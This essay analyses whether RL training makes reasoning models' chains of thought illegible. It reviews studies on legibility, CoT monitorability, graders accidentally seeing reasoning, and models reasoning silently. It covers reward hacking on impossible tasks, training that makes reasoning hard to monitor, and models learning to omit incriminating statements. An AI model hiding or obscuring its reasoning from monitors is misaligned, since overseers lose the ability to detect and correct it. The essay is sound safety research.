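On an English problem, a 1,000-word chain of thought with 50 Chinese words would receive a language reward of 0.95, which is 0.05 less than if it were entirely in English. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, the Chinese words would increase the expected total reward only if they raised the chance of success by more than five percentage points. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the language reward caused "a slight degradation in the model's performance", which the team accepted because people preferred the more readable text.

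The accuracy loss could mean that the mixed-language text was useful, though adding almost any second objective can reduce accuracy. The formula also penalizes invented language and borrowed human habits alike. It penalizes a bilingual person's 至少 ("at least") in an English sentence as much as a random Chinese word. If 1a3orn is right in *The unintelligibility is ours* that much of a model's shorthand comes from notes people wrote to themselves, then a language penalty could suppress that shorthand too. A small drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model had to give up an inhuman code.

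Another weakness of a language-consistency reward is that it can suppress the most visible form of drift without reducing semantic drift. If a model uses "scoreboard" to mean whoever is grading it, the word still counts as English and earns the full reward.

R1's readability can't be credited to the prior alone, because the examples and the language reward also encouraged it. Later in training, DeepSeek added a safety reward that scored both the reasoning and the answer, while the helpfulness reward scored only the final summary. For this stage, the team lowered the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, from 1 to 0.7 because higher temperatures produced incoherent text.

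### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

Sullivan and Koller compared reinforcement learning with imitation on three base models, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They trained separate copies of each on GSM8K, using either RLVR or supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's worked solutions. They chose weak models so that school mathematics could stand in for a task at the frontier. They ran each combination of model and method with five random seeds, for 30 runs in total.

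To measure legibility, they cut off each chain of thought at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of its length. Three small chat models, each with between half a billion and one billion parameters, read each fragment and guessed the writer's answer. The models didn't see the question, so they couldn't solve the problem independently. A guess counted as successful if it matched the writer's answer, even when that answer was wrong. In the earlier shopping example, a reader who sees that the notebooks cost 12 and the pens cost 4 can guess 16 before the text states it.

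Each legibility gap in the table below is the area between two curves that plot the readers' success against fragment length. A negative gap means the readers found the RLVR text harder to follow than the fine-tuned text.

| Model | Accuracy before training | After RLVR | After fine-tuning | Legibility gap, best checkpoints | Legibility gap, similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
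| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The last column shows the gaps between checkpoints matched as closely as possible for accuracy. Sullivan and Koller made this comparison because competent reasoning is easier to follow, and fine-tuning had made Llama and Gemma more accurate than RLVR had. For those two models, they used the fine-tuned checkpoints closest in accuracy to the RLVR models. For Qwen, where RLVR had done better, they used less accurate RLVR checkpoints. The gaps hardly changed, so the difference in final accuracy doesn't explain them.

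Qwen's result fits the paper's hypothesis that drift comes from discovering new behaviour. After answering a question, the untrained models went on to invent more questions, and the reward counted only the last answer. Qwen's last answer was right 20% of the time. In another 41% of cases its first answer was right, but it lost the reward by carrying on. Learning to stop would have taken it from 20% to 61%, about two-thirds of its rise to 79%. Llama and Gemma, the two models whose text became harder to follow, couldn't gain much this way.

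But "new behaviour" may be too strong a description of what Llama and Gemma learned. Sullivan and Koller's runs drew at least 64 attempts at each problem. If Llama's initial 8% success rate had applied equally to every problem, 99.5% of groups of 64 attempts would have included at least one right answer. Yue and colleagues would call reinforcing such answers sharpening. Success rates vary between problems, so the real figure would be lower, but the model had to produce some right answers before RLVR could reinforce anything.

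With only three models, the effect of novelty is also hard to separate from other differences between them. Gemma began with the lowest accuracy, so its task was the most novel by Sullivan and Koller's measure, yet its text drifted less than Llama's. Their explanation is that a model that rarely succeeds gets little training signal and can't move far from where it began. That is plausible, but their account then predicts little drift both on tasks that are easy for a model and on tasks that are far too hard. Testing it would take many tasks of graded difficulty.

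### How strange the less legible text was

Sullivan and Koller's sample texts are all recognisably English. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has 80 and Toulouse has 160. Llama's RLVR version adds 80 and 160, calls the sum, 240, the total for all three cities, and then adds Seattle's 20 to reach the correct answer of 260. Someone who read only as far as 240 would probably guess the wrong answer. In another problem, Siobhan has two fewer jewels than Aaron, who has 25, and the model writes "2 - 25 = 23". Gemma's version of a problem about sausages includes the statement "Chicken sausages are 38" twice.

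A person who had read the question could follow all of this. The sheep example is still relevant to monitoring because the model described an intermediate result wrongly and reached the right answer anyway. Training that rewards only the final answer doesn't penalize the wrong description. But such a small model may simply have made a mistake, as with the dog-grooming problem.

The legibility gaps also don't show how far either method had moved the models from the base model, because Sullivan and Koller scored only trained models. The gaps would look the same if fine-tuning had made the text clearer and RLVR had left it unchanged. The fine-tuned models also learned from tidy human solutions to the same type of problem, which is about as favourable to legibility as training can be. A comparison with fine-tuning on another model's strange reasoning might well have found RLVR more legible, and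 Sullivan and Koller's theorem about supervised fine-tuning allows for this.

The readers were also weak, since a half-billion-parameter model may lose track of an unusual sentence that a person or a larger monitor would understand at once. The experiment capped outputs at 256 tokens, so it can't reveal habits that develop over thousands of tokens of reasoning. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the small models and single dataset limit their results, and that the text never became as illegible as some reasoning from frontier models.

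Replacing a chain of thought with one of similar length from a different problem lowered the probability of the original answer for every model, which confirmed that the models were using what they wrote. For Qwen after RLVR, the average drop was more than 80 percentage points. The results were less convincing for the Gemma checkpoints compared at similar accuracy. Their confidence in the answer didn't rise steadily as they were given more of their own reasoning, which makes the −0.18 in the table harder to interpret.

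### Whether separate runs develop separate dialects

In a second test, Sullivan and Koller replaced the chat models with the writer's siblings, the models from the other four runs with the same base model and training method. RLVR siblings understood each other less well than fine-tuned siblings did for Llama (−0.17) and Gemma (−0.09), but much better for Qwen (0.56). The pattern was the same when accuracy was similar. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each drifting run drifted in a different direction, and that even a monitor trained on the same data might not understand a model's reasoning.

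Random drift would produce separate dialects, since chance would make different odd wordings common in different runs. But the fine-tuned siblings had all imitated the same solutions, so they would naturally write alike. Text that is hard for everyone to follow would also be hard for siblings, whether or not the siblings had separate dialects. For both Llama and Gemma, the gap was smaller with sibling readers than with outside ones, which could mean that the siblings shared some habits. It could also reflect differences in how well the two sets of readers did the task. A more direct test would compare how well a model follows its own text with how well it follows a sibling's.

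The size of the gaps is also uncertain, because the area under a curve depends on the scale of its horizontal axis. If the axis runs from 0 to 0.9, Qwen's 0.56 means an average difference of more than 60 percentage points across all the fragments. That is hardly possible, since readers can guess very little from the first half of a chain of thought. If each tenth of the text counts as one unit instead, Llama's −0.24 means an average difference of less than three points. The signs and relative sizes of these numbers are therefore more informative than the numbers themselves.

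### Experiments that push a model away from its prior

Other researchers have tried to produce drift on purpose. In *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a team from SPAR, a research mentoring programme, used GRPO to train models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters that had already learned to imitate R1's reasoning. They varied the sampling temperature, the KL term and the text length that the reward favoured.

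Temperature had the largest effect. At temperature T, a model chooses each token with a probability proportional to p^(1/T), where p is the token's probability at a temperature of 1. Suppose 100,000 nonsense tokens are each a billionth as likely as the most likely token. At a temperature of 1, their combined probability is one ten-thousandth of that token's. At 1.5, each is a millionth as likely, and together they are a tenth as likely. The sampling argument for the prior assumes that a model will hardly ever write such text, and this assumption fails at high temperatures.

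With a temperature of 1.5 and a small extra reward for randomness, several runs on GSM8K kept or improved their accuracy while their text filled with nonsense. One chain of thought about saving for an iPhone mixed scraps of computer code and words from several writing systems with clear English sentences that subtracted 240 from 800 and divided the result by 80. Runs with a temperature of 1.3 or without the extra reward produced little or no nonsense.

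In a longer run on about 64,000 problems, the smaller model eventually wrote some nonsense even at a normal sampling temperature. Training had therefore changed its weights, and the odd words no longer came only from random sampling. This fits the earlier "lantern" example, in which training also reinforced a stray word. Still, the legible steps were enough to solve the problem, and the team concluded that the models had mostly learned to ignore the rest.

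The SPAR team noted that the same odd tokens, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", recurred in runs with different random seeds. This suggests that the starting model makes some kinds of nonsense more likely than others. The finding doesn't contradict Sullivan and Koller's result, because they measured whether models understood each other, not which tokens recurred.

The nonsense also spread to the final answers. This is weak evidence about whether training on answers protects reasoning, because the reward depended on the result and not on whether the text around it made sense.

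The team then reversed the KL penalty, rewarding the model for moving away from the reference. Many models solved the problem in ordinary English and then added a long tail of repeated symbols. The symbols increased the divergence without disrupting the reasoning, so total KL can be a very poor measure of legibility. At a temperature of 0.3, models rarely sampled anything unusual, so the same kind of incentive had little effect and they often stayed fully legible to the end of training.

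The team used length budgets to try to produce compressed reasoning, but found no good example of text that was both illegible and useful. With a budget of 50 tokens on every problem, the larger model learned to write almost exactly 50 tokens and mostly stopped doing useful calculations. When the team reduced the budget gradually, the average response fell to about 180 tokens, and accuracy dropped from a peak of 80% to 47%. The remaining reasoning was sometimes incoherent but generally legible. As in the earlier experiment with Llama-3.2-1B, leaving out work was easier for the models than compressing it.

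A commenter on the study reported a different result after training Qwen3-4B to forecast events. The task was too hard for the model, and its reasoning had been getting shorter. When the commenter penalised chains of thought for straying too far from 1,000 tokens, the text became strange, and a target of about 1,600 tokens made it completely unreadable. A target of 600 with a wide margin left it normal. Higher temperatures produced more gibberish sooner. The commenter had deleted the logs, so this is only an anecdote, but it suggests that a model forced to write more than it can use may pad its reasoning with nonsense.

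*Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* reports that a small model rewarded for correct answers and unreadable reasoning never produced text that was both unreadable and useful, even after about 4,000 training steps.

OpenAI got a similar result with a larger model. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues rewarded a model the size of o4-mini for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. The model mainly learned to write much less. Monitorability kept falling after the length had settled, and some chains of thought consisted of a single filler word such as "Weasel". Guan and colleagues thought the model was unlikely to be using a hidden code but couldn't fully rule it out.

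Together, these experiments are fairly good evidence that useful codes are hard for small and medium-sized models to find, even with a direct incentive. They are weaker evidence about larger models, which might know enough about language to invent a workable code. They also reveal little about semantic drift, because nobody tracked whether familiar words took on new meanings.

### Gibberish in a larger run

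People in the forum dispute over drift cite *CWM* (2025), a paper by Meta's FAIR CodeGen team. It describes a 32-billion-parameter coding model trained with pretraining, mid-training, supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and software engineering. In the passage quoted in the dispute, the team reports that gibberish usually earns less reward and becomes rarer early in reinforcement learning, but can increase again later as "successful gibberish trajectories get reinforced", especially in software engineering tasks where the model acts over many turns.

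Both parts of this observation fit the earlier selection argument. If attempts with gibberish succeed half as often as others, the odds of gibberish halve every round. But the gibberish that remains may be the kind that doesn't lower the success rate, and training would then stop selecting against it. This is more likely in long software tasks, where a single reward at the end applies to thousands of tokens, most of which had little effect on the outcome.

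This is better evidence for drift than the high-temperature experiments, since Meta was trying to build a good model rather than produce nonsense. One sceptic in the dispute accepted it as some evidence that reinforcement learning can reinforce gibberish. However, the quoted passage doesn't show how often the gibberish appeared or whether it helped the model. CWM's prior was also unusual, because its mid-training data included line-by-line records of more than 120 million Python functions being run and three million attempts by other language models to fix software. Meta released the model's weights after each of mid-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so other researchers could measure how much gibberish each stage produced.

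### Monitorability during OpenAI's training runs

The largest runs with published measurements are OpenAI's. Guan and colleagues tested checkpoints from the reinforcement learning of o3 and an early version of GPT-5.1 Codex Max. They report that OpenAI puts no direct pressure on the style or content of the chain of thought during this training, though pressure on the answer may affect it indirectly.

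They asked GPT-5 Thinking, acting as the monitor, to detect particular facts about a model's behaviour. In some tests, for example, they gave a model an impossible coding task, so that it could pass only by cheating, and the monitor had to find evidence of this. Other tests asked whether a hint had influenced an answer or which theorem a solution relied on. For most tests, the score was

monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate

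If the monitor catches 90% of the cheating and wrongly flags 5% of honest work, the score is 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.86. Guessing at random gives 0.25.

In both runs, average monitorability rose early in training and then stayed roughly level, apart from a considerable drop in the middle of the Codex Max run. These changes largely followed the length of the reasoning. o3's monitorability fell on three artificial tests. Guan and colleagues attribute two of the declines to shorter reasoning and the third to a behaviour that had become too rare to measure well. They conclude that reinforcement learning did not meaningfully degrade monitorability at OpenAI's current scale, but stress that they studied only two runs.

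This is strong evidence that large-scale reinforcement learning doesn't quickly make reasoning useless to a monitor, but much weaker evidence that the language stayed the same. Longer reasoning gives the monitor more chances to notice something, which can hide a loss of clarity. If each passage in a chain of thought has a 10% chance of revealing what the monitor is looking for, ten passages would reveal it 65% of the time. If drift halves the chance per passage but the reasoning becomes three times as long, the monitor would succeed 79% of the time.

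The monitor was also an OpenAI model. Guan and colleagues mention that models and monitors from the same company may share language quirks, which could inflate the scores. A person might not be able to follow text that GPT-5 Thinking interprets correctly.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya's study of "watchers" and "scoreboard" also looked at o3's reinforcement learning, though not necessarily the same part of it. Together, the two studies suggest that some words can acquire new meanings while a capable monitor still detects most of the behaviours it checks for. If the odd wording had hidden information that the tests required, average monitorability should have fallen. But the average covers only the behaviours OpenAI chose to test, and a shifted word could still mislead a monitor about something else.

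## What released models show and how their training histories confuse the picture

The strangest publicly known reasoning comes from OpenAI's o3 and its close relatives. Most other reasoning models write text that an outsider can follow. This would be good evidence that the pretraining prior limits drift if those models had learned from outcomes alone, but developers rarely disclose enough to check this. The training histories that are partly known usually include some training on the reasoning text itself.

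### How common the odd words are in OpenAI's models

In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a paper on training models not to scheme (pursue hidden aims). It compared word frequencies in o3's reasoning with those in web text from about 2017. According to a forum commenter who cited its figures, "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often in the reasoning as in the web text.

The ratio is so large partly because the word is rare in web text. If it made up one in ten million tokens on the web (an invented figure), it would make up six in every thousand tokens of the reasoning, or about 60 in a 10,000-token chain of thought. Those 60 uses would add about 600 nats of KL divergence from web text, more than half of what a KL penalty with β at 0.001 could allow. On these numbers, either o3's training had no effective KL penalty or the reference model already used "overshadow" far more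 than people do.

1a3orn suspected that the published examples might be the oddest one in a thousand. Schoen, who worked on the paper, replied that it nearly always showed randomly chosen examples alongside the selected ones. The odd words were also more common when o3 answered GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, than in the tests for scheming, so researchers hadn't produced them by asking the model about deception. 1a3orn conceded that the words are very common, but was still reluctant to conclude much from transcripts that other people had chosen.

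Some of the words do have a use. In the alignment tests in Schoen and Nitishinskaya's post, "Redwood" appeared up to 0.35 times per 1,000 reasoning tokens. Redwood Research is a real AI safety organisation, and one transcript contains a guess that the task might come from "Redwood RL research" on exploiting oversight. Schoen also thinks o3 uses "Myself" fairly consistently for the persona that writes the reasoning, as distinct from ChatGPT, which writes the answer. nostalgebraist had the same idea at first but came to doubt it, because "I" or "we" could replace "Myself" in most examples.

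GPT-5 kept part of this vocabulary. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, included excerpts of reasoning in its reports on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The commenter who cited the "overshadow" figure finds the excerpts similar to o3's reasoning and points to the shared words "marinade" and "illusions". METR also noticed that GPT-5 sometimes correctly identified that it was in a test but wrongly attributed the test to groups such as Redwood Research. Two published chains of thought from GPT-5.2 contain none of o3's well-known words, though the same commenter thinks they still read like o3's.

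These models are not independent examples of drift. They may share a base model, and 1a3orn guesses that OpenAI saved time by training the GPT-5 series on o3's reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* confirms that OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes models on the outputs of earlier ones. If "marinade" reached GPT-5 that way, GPT-5 inherited the drift from o3 and is not a second case of it. 1a3orn wondered why OpenAI wouldn't filter out the strange text first, and suggested that nearly every o3 transcript contained some, so filtering would leave too little clean text.

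Inheritance from o3 explains the language mixing in GPT-5.3-Codex less well. That model's system card (the safety report published with a model) includes Apollo's figure of 0.55% non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. Non-Latin script was nearly absent from the two earlier models, so the more than 30-fold increase probably came from something new in training. Apollo reports that the foreign words often made sense as substitutes for English ones and were more frequent when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops.

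### Readable reasoning from other developers

nostalgebraist thinks the contrast with other companies is the most important fact in the record. In nostalgebraist's experience, models in the Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi, StepFun, MiMo and Longcat families all write reasoning much closer to ordinary English than o3's. Several are more capable than o3 or probably had much more reinforcement learning. If capability or the amount of training determined how strange the text became, o3 shouldn't be the extreme case.

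In one comparison, DeepSeek-R1 and o3 answered the same chemistry question. DeepSeek-R1 considered at length whether a carbon atom could carry both a fluorine and a hydroxyl group, and wrote "Perhaps I misread the name." Anyone who knows some chemistry can follow its reasoning. o3 began with recognisable chemistry but repeatedly broke off into lines like "But vantage illusions parted" and "Let's marinade." 1a3orn, who has read hundreds of chains of thought from open-weight models, reports seeing nothing like these lines in any of them.

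Both writers rely on their own reading rather than a scored sample. The way a company runs an open-weight model can also change the text it produces. nostalgebraist has seen badly configured servers make R1 produce what looks like a random mix of tokens, in both its reasoning and its answers, and suspects that this affected the R1 examples in Jose's comparison of 14 models. Jose replied that the services returning clean text were the ones running a compressed version of R1, and that he remembered finding illegible reasoning fairly consistently after excluding those services.

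nostalgebraist also finds OpenAI's models odd outside their reasoning. The answers of o3 have unusual typography, and a later chat model, GPT-5.2, often announces how it is going to handle a tense conversation, with headings such as "I want to say this gently (but firmly)". In nostalgebraist's view, these are verbal reflexes that training has reinforced too strongly and that the models then use indiscriminately. If so, part of o3's strangeness may come from how one company trains its models, with or without a reward that ignores the reasoning. The oddities in the answers are much milder, though, and nobody has shown that they have the same cause.

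### Where Claude's readability comes from

Claude's reasoning usually reads like polished prose. Schoen points out that it lacks the clipped phrases that a length penalty would encourage, such as "linter complaining" for "The linter is complaining" (a linter is a program that checks code). He infers that Anthropic's training pushed the reasoning to read well, either intentionally or as a side effect of training on answers.

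nostalgebraist prefers an explanation based on where reinforcement learning starts. By nostalgebraist's account of Anthropic's statements, the company supervised the reasoning directly during reinforcement learning until recently, but stopped with the Claude 4.5 models. Those models still learned to imitate reasoning from earlier Claudes before their own reinforcement learning began. If large-scale training always made reasoning illegible unless something penalised illegible text, the newer Claudes should be harder to read than the older ones. They aren't, as far as nostalgebraist can tell. The proposed reason is that a readable starting point sent training along a readable path, and so protected the models against drift.

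According to Redwood Research, Anthropic later disclosed that it had accidentally exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to the grading programs in 8% of their reinforcement learning episodes. The reasoning could therefore have affected the grades. Schoen considers this a reason to put less weight on the good-starting-point explanation. nostalgebraist answers that the graders had no instructions about what to do with the reasoning, so it isn't obvious that the grading made it more readable.

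The training histories that outsiders can piece together look like this.

| Model | Known training on the reasoning text | How the reasoning reads |
|---|---|---|
| Claude before 4.5 | Direct supervision during reinforcement learning | Plain English |
| Claude 4.5 | Imitation of earlier Claudes' reasoning | Plain English |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | The same imitation; graders could see the reasoning in 8% of episodes | Plain English |
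| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | A reward for putting it inside the right tags | Mixed languages, often hard to read |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Readable examples and a language-consistency reward | Mostly plain English, though Jose found exceptions |
| o3 before safety training | None known | Odd words and shifted meanings |
| o3 as released | Imitation during safety training | As before, with long runs of filler words |
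| Gemini and Grok | Not disclosed | Close to plain English, in nostalgebraist's experience |

R1-Zero and the early o3, the two models with no known training on the content of their reasoning, both produce reasoning that is hard to read, which favours Schoen's view. But nostalgebraist remembers R1-Zero as much more legible than o3, so a reward that ignores wording doesn't determine how far the wording will drift from ordinary language. Also, R1-Zero's main oddity was mixing two languages that its base model had already learned well.

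Under either explanation, Claude is a poor test of the pretraining prior. Even the 4.5 models, which have the cleanest history of any recent Claude, began with reasoning copied from models that Anthropic had directly trained to reason in a certain way. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research at first disagreed with Schoen about Claude's reasoning, but later guessed that every Anthropic reasoning model has had substantial training of this kind, counting imitation and leaks. If nostalgebraist is right, Claude shows that a readable style can survive a good deal of reinforcement learning once a developer has trained it in. A company could then supervise the reasoning of one model without having to supervise that of its successors. But this wouldn't show that a habit of human language learned in pretraining would have been enough on its own.

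Outsiders can't do much better with the information developers now publish. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators for developers to report, including how natural and faithful the reasoning is. Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none reported all four.

### What accidental grading changed

Like Anthropic, OpenAI mistakenly let some graders read the reasoning of the models they scored. It found the error after building a system to search its past training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, an affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories (complete attempts at a task). OpenAI concluded that this was unlikely to have harmed monitorability much, and Redwood Research reviewed the evidence before publication.

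That evidence came from three checks. OpenAI compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that couldn't and found no measurable difference in the rewards they gave. Monitorability, scored by Guan and colleagues' method, stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated the training for a smaller model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and got the same result. In separate experiments, it deliberately put pressure on properties of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded, and found amounts of training that weren't enough to change them. All but one of these experiments used more affected samples than any released model had.

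Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agreed, and judged that the investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern raised by the mistake. The remaining worry is about rare statements. If a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader marked it down only there, this would happen in about 15 of every million trajectories (the review gives 150 because of a multiplication error). Over a long training run, the model could learn to omit those statements while its average monitorability stayed the same. The reviewer thought it plausible but unlikely, at perhaps 3%, that the training had suppressed something like this.

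A small percentage is less reassuring in a run this large. The comparison of graders was too imprecise to rule out that seeing the reasoning changed 1% of their scores. The reviewer supposed that the whole run might have used ten trillion tokens, in which case 1% of the affected 1.5% would be 1.5 billion tokens. That could be more training than almost any published study of how fast monitorability declines has used.

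The same reasoning applies to readability. Suppose Anthropic's graders could see the chain of thought in 8% of episodes, and in those episodes gave a readable one 0.05 more reward than a strange one. Averaged over all episodes, the advantage is 0.004. If both styles otherwise earn 0.6, and each round of training multiplies the model's use of a style in proportion to the reward it earns, the odds of the strange style fall by about 0.7% per round. After about 700 rounds, they are a hundredth of what they were. A preference too small for anyone to notice could therefore counteract drift that has no steady direction.

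It is not known whether the graders had any such preference. OpenAI's experiments are some evidence against a large effect, since tone, which is close to readability, didn't change. But Anthropic exposed a share of its episodes more than five times as large, and none of OpenAI's published checks measured how easily a person could follow the text. The Redwood reviewer thinks that imitation of older models' outputs and spillover from rewards on the answer may well matter more for monitorability than these accidents. Both would also affect wording, and both are part of normal training, so a developer that prevented every such accident would still not have a model trained on outcomes alone.

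### Why o3 became stranger after safety training

Schoen and his colleagues later obtained a few transcripts from o3 after its capabilities training but before its safety training. "Myself" and "Redwood" were already common in them, but long repetitions such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" were far rarer than in the released model. OpenAI's safety training used deliberative alignment, a method that fine-tunes the reasoning directly to teach a model to think about its safety rules before it answers. Schoen concludes that this stage produced most of the repetition. He had not expected this, because he understood from OpenAI's papers that its safety training had little effect on legibility.

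This removes the most famous example from the case for drift. People have cited o3's repeated filler for more than a year as a sign of what outcome-only rewards do to language, but it now seems to have come mostly from imitation. Schoen accepts this, but complains that his opponents keep arguing about the filler when his claim is about words changing meaning.

The result is also a problem for anyone who takes readable reasoning as a sign of undisclosed training. Schoen suspects that developers trained the reasoning of models that read well, including OpenAI's own later ones. But in the one case where outsiders know that OpenAI applied such training, the text got worse. nostalgebraist argues that if fine-tuning o3's reasoning surprised everyone by making it less legible, nobody should be confident about which way Anthropic's accident pushed Claude. Schoen replies that the two kinds of pressure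 differ: imitation during safety training happened to increase loops in one model, whereas a reward that favours helpful, harmless-sounding reasoning is well known to make models hide things.

His distinction is sound, but it doesn't settle what an uninstructed grader would reward. The good-starting-point explanation also depends on imitation passing on a readable style, and o3's safety training shows that imitation can instead make the style less readable. The safety examples themselves may have contained odd words that the model then copied too often, though the transcripts can't confirm this.

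The early o3 is also awkward for nostalgebraist and 1a3orn, because its text has no long loops and they can't dismiss it as a side effect of safety training. nostalgebraist agrees that it is still much less legible than the reasoning of any other model, including R1-Zero, and takes this as further evidence that o3 is an outlier. 1a3orn had played down changes like the new use of "watchers", describing them as words taking on slightly more formal meanings. Schoen replied that this description doesn't fit how the transcripts use several of the terms. He has the better evidence on this narrow question, since he and Nitishinskaya tracked the terms through training. But that evidence comes from one model, and outsiders can read only a small sample from before safety training.

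### Whether a released model could count against the drift view

nostalgebraist's complaint that no observation could count against Schoen's view is mainly about how he uses examples. When Jose's study found illegible text from R1, Schoen cited it in favour of drift. When nostalgebraist objected that R1 is usually easy to read, he replied that DeepSeek had taken steps to make it so. For Gemini and Grok, he says that nobody outside knows what pressure the developers applied. nostalgebraist didn't claim that this made the view false, but said that if the record is too confused to test it, both sides should stop arguing from particular models.

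Schoen replies that the relevant model is R1-Zero, which had no such protection. Its text was poor enough that DeepSeek changed the method for R1, and even then some illegibility remained. He also thinks that models with undisclosed training should count as evidence for neither side, and objects to nostalgebraist and 1a3orn counting them as evidence for a good starting point. He argues that their objection to his view applies to theirs too. If every strange model can be explained by its own fault in training, their view fits any result, and it couldn't have predicted the foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex. nostalgebraist says that a few months earlier one would have expected roughly what happened, with OpenAI's models staying odd and Anthropic's staying clear, but admits to saying so after the fact.

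Some arithmetic shows how much of this asymmetry is reasonable. Suppose that a model trained without any countermeasure ends up with strange language in its reasoning 80% of the time if Schoen is right and 20% of the time if nostalgebraist is right. Suppose also that some developers secretly use a countermeasure that always works.

| Share of developers with a hidden countermeasure | One readable model | Nine readable families | One strange model |
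|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 to 1 against drift | About 262,000 to 1 against drift | 4 to 1 for drift |
| Half | 1.5 to 1 against drift | 38 to 1 against drift | 4 to 1 for drift |
| Nine in ten | 1.07 to 1 against drift | 1.8 to 1 against drift | 4 to 1 for drift |

The table's entries are odds for someone who began with no opinion. The nine readable families nostalgebraist named would be overwhelming evidence if no developer had interfered with their reasoning. If nine in ten developers had, the same families would be weaker evidence than a single strange model. So learning a lot from o3 and little from Gemini isn't a fallacy. The table also treats the families as independent, and they are less so if developers train on one another's outputs.

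But Schoen's position depends on hidden countermeasures being common, and he has only indirect evidence of them outside Anthropic and DeepSeek. o3's safety training also shows that a countermeasure doesn't always work. There are also fewer separate cases of strange reasoning than there seem to be, because o3 and the GPT-5 series probably count as one. R1-Zero and Meta's CWM, the coding model in which gibberish returned late in training, are separate cases, but they produced mixed languages and nonsense. Only o3 has a published record of ordinary words changing their meaning during training, which is the kind of drift Schoen says to expect by default.

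The two writers did not reach agreement. Schoen felt that his specific points kept getting merged into a caricature, and nostalgebraist could no longer say what they disagreed about. Their positions are closer than their tone suggests, since both think the right training could keep reasoning readable.

### Plain English and unwritten work

The pretraining prior affects which words a model writes but doesn't force it to write out its reasoning. By late 2026, several groups had evidence that frontier models need to write it out less. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) found that models did better without a chain of thought when their base models had lower perplexity. Some changes to the architecture also helped.

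This result is a problem for the argument from the prior. A base model with lower perplexity has learned the patterns of its mostly human training text more closely, which should make its writing more humanlike, but it also has less need to write out its reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence for the same strong correlation and asks every frontier laboratory to publish its own figures.

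The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on 2 December, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The findings draw on tests of models before their release. The technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, adds that some of these properties are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated. In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing any steps. According to a Chinese press account, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the previous best among the tested models.

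These results describe what Astra can do when it has to work silently. A model with that ability might still write everything out when it is free to, but Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers believe Astra does reason less in visible text. Constantin notes that a 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, whose co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, asked developers to report such changes.

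Part of the dispute concerns Astra's architecture. draganover cites a report by The Information that Astra is a looped transformer. An ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes its data through a fixed stack of layers once for each token. A looped transformer passes the data through the same layers several times, which researchers call recurrent depth. With 100 layers and four passes, for example, it could carry out 400 layers of computation in sequence before writing a token. A KL penalty compares the probabilities of written tokens, so it doesn't directly penalize extra computation between them. AISI measured what the model can do, not how the network does it, so its measurement doesn't depend on whether the report is right.

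A shorter chain of thought gives a monitor less evidence, even when every word is clear. Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. If each passage has a 10% chance of revealing what the monitor is looking for, as in the earlier example, cutting ten passages to two equally readable ones lowers the monitor's chance of success from 65% to 19%.

Cost pushes in the same direction. The Russian business outlet Инк, summarising OpenAI's research, says a smaller model with long reasoning can sometimes match a stronger model with short reasoning. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power, which is expensive for a company handling millions of requests. 1a3orn expects costs to discourage inhuman reasoning because it is inefficient. The same costs could also discourage companies from paying for much reasoning text of any kind.

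A model that doesn't need its reasoning text can keep that text tidy with little loss in performance, so plain English from such a model is weak evidence that the pretraining prior has prevented drift under training pressure. Epoch AI found an early hint of this in Claude Opus 4.5, which scored the same on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, however much reasoning it could write beforehand. GPT-5.1 scored higher when it could write more. However, Opus 4.5 did benefit from extra reasoning on an easier competition benchmark. Epoch suggested that Opus may have done its reasoning between turns on FrontierMath, since that test let the model work over many turns.

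## Whether the strange text does useful work

Reinforcement learning will keep favouring odd text if it helps a model reach right answers, and longer training should then produce more of it. If the text is only a by-product, reinforcement learning does not steadily push against the pretraining prior, and a developer could train the oddities away without making the model worse at its tasks.

The strange text may be useful because the model has come to depend on it and does worse without it, or because it works better than plain English would have. Someone who has kept notes in a private shorthand for years depends on it, even if ordinary writing would have served just as well. Training would steadily favor the strange text over English only if it worked better. But even if the model merely depends on it, a monitor can't safely skip the parts that make no sense.

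### Jose's study of 14 models

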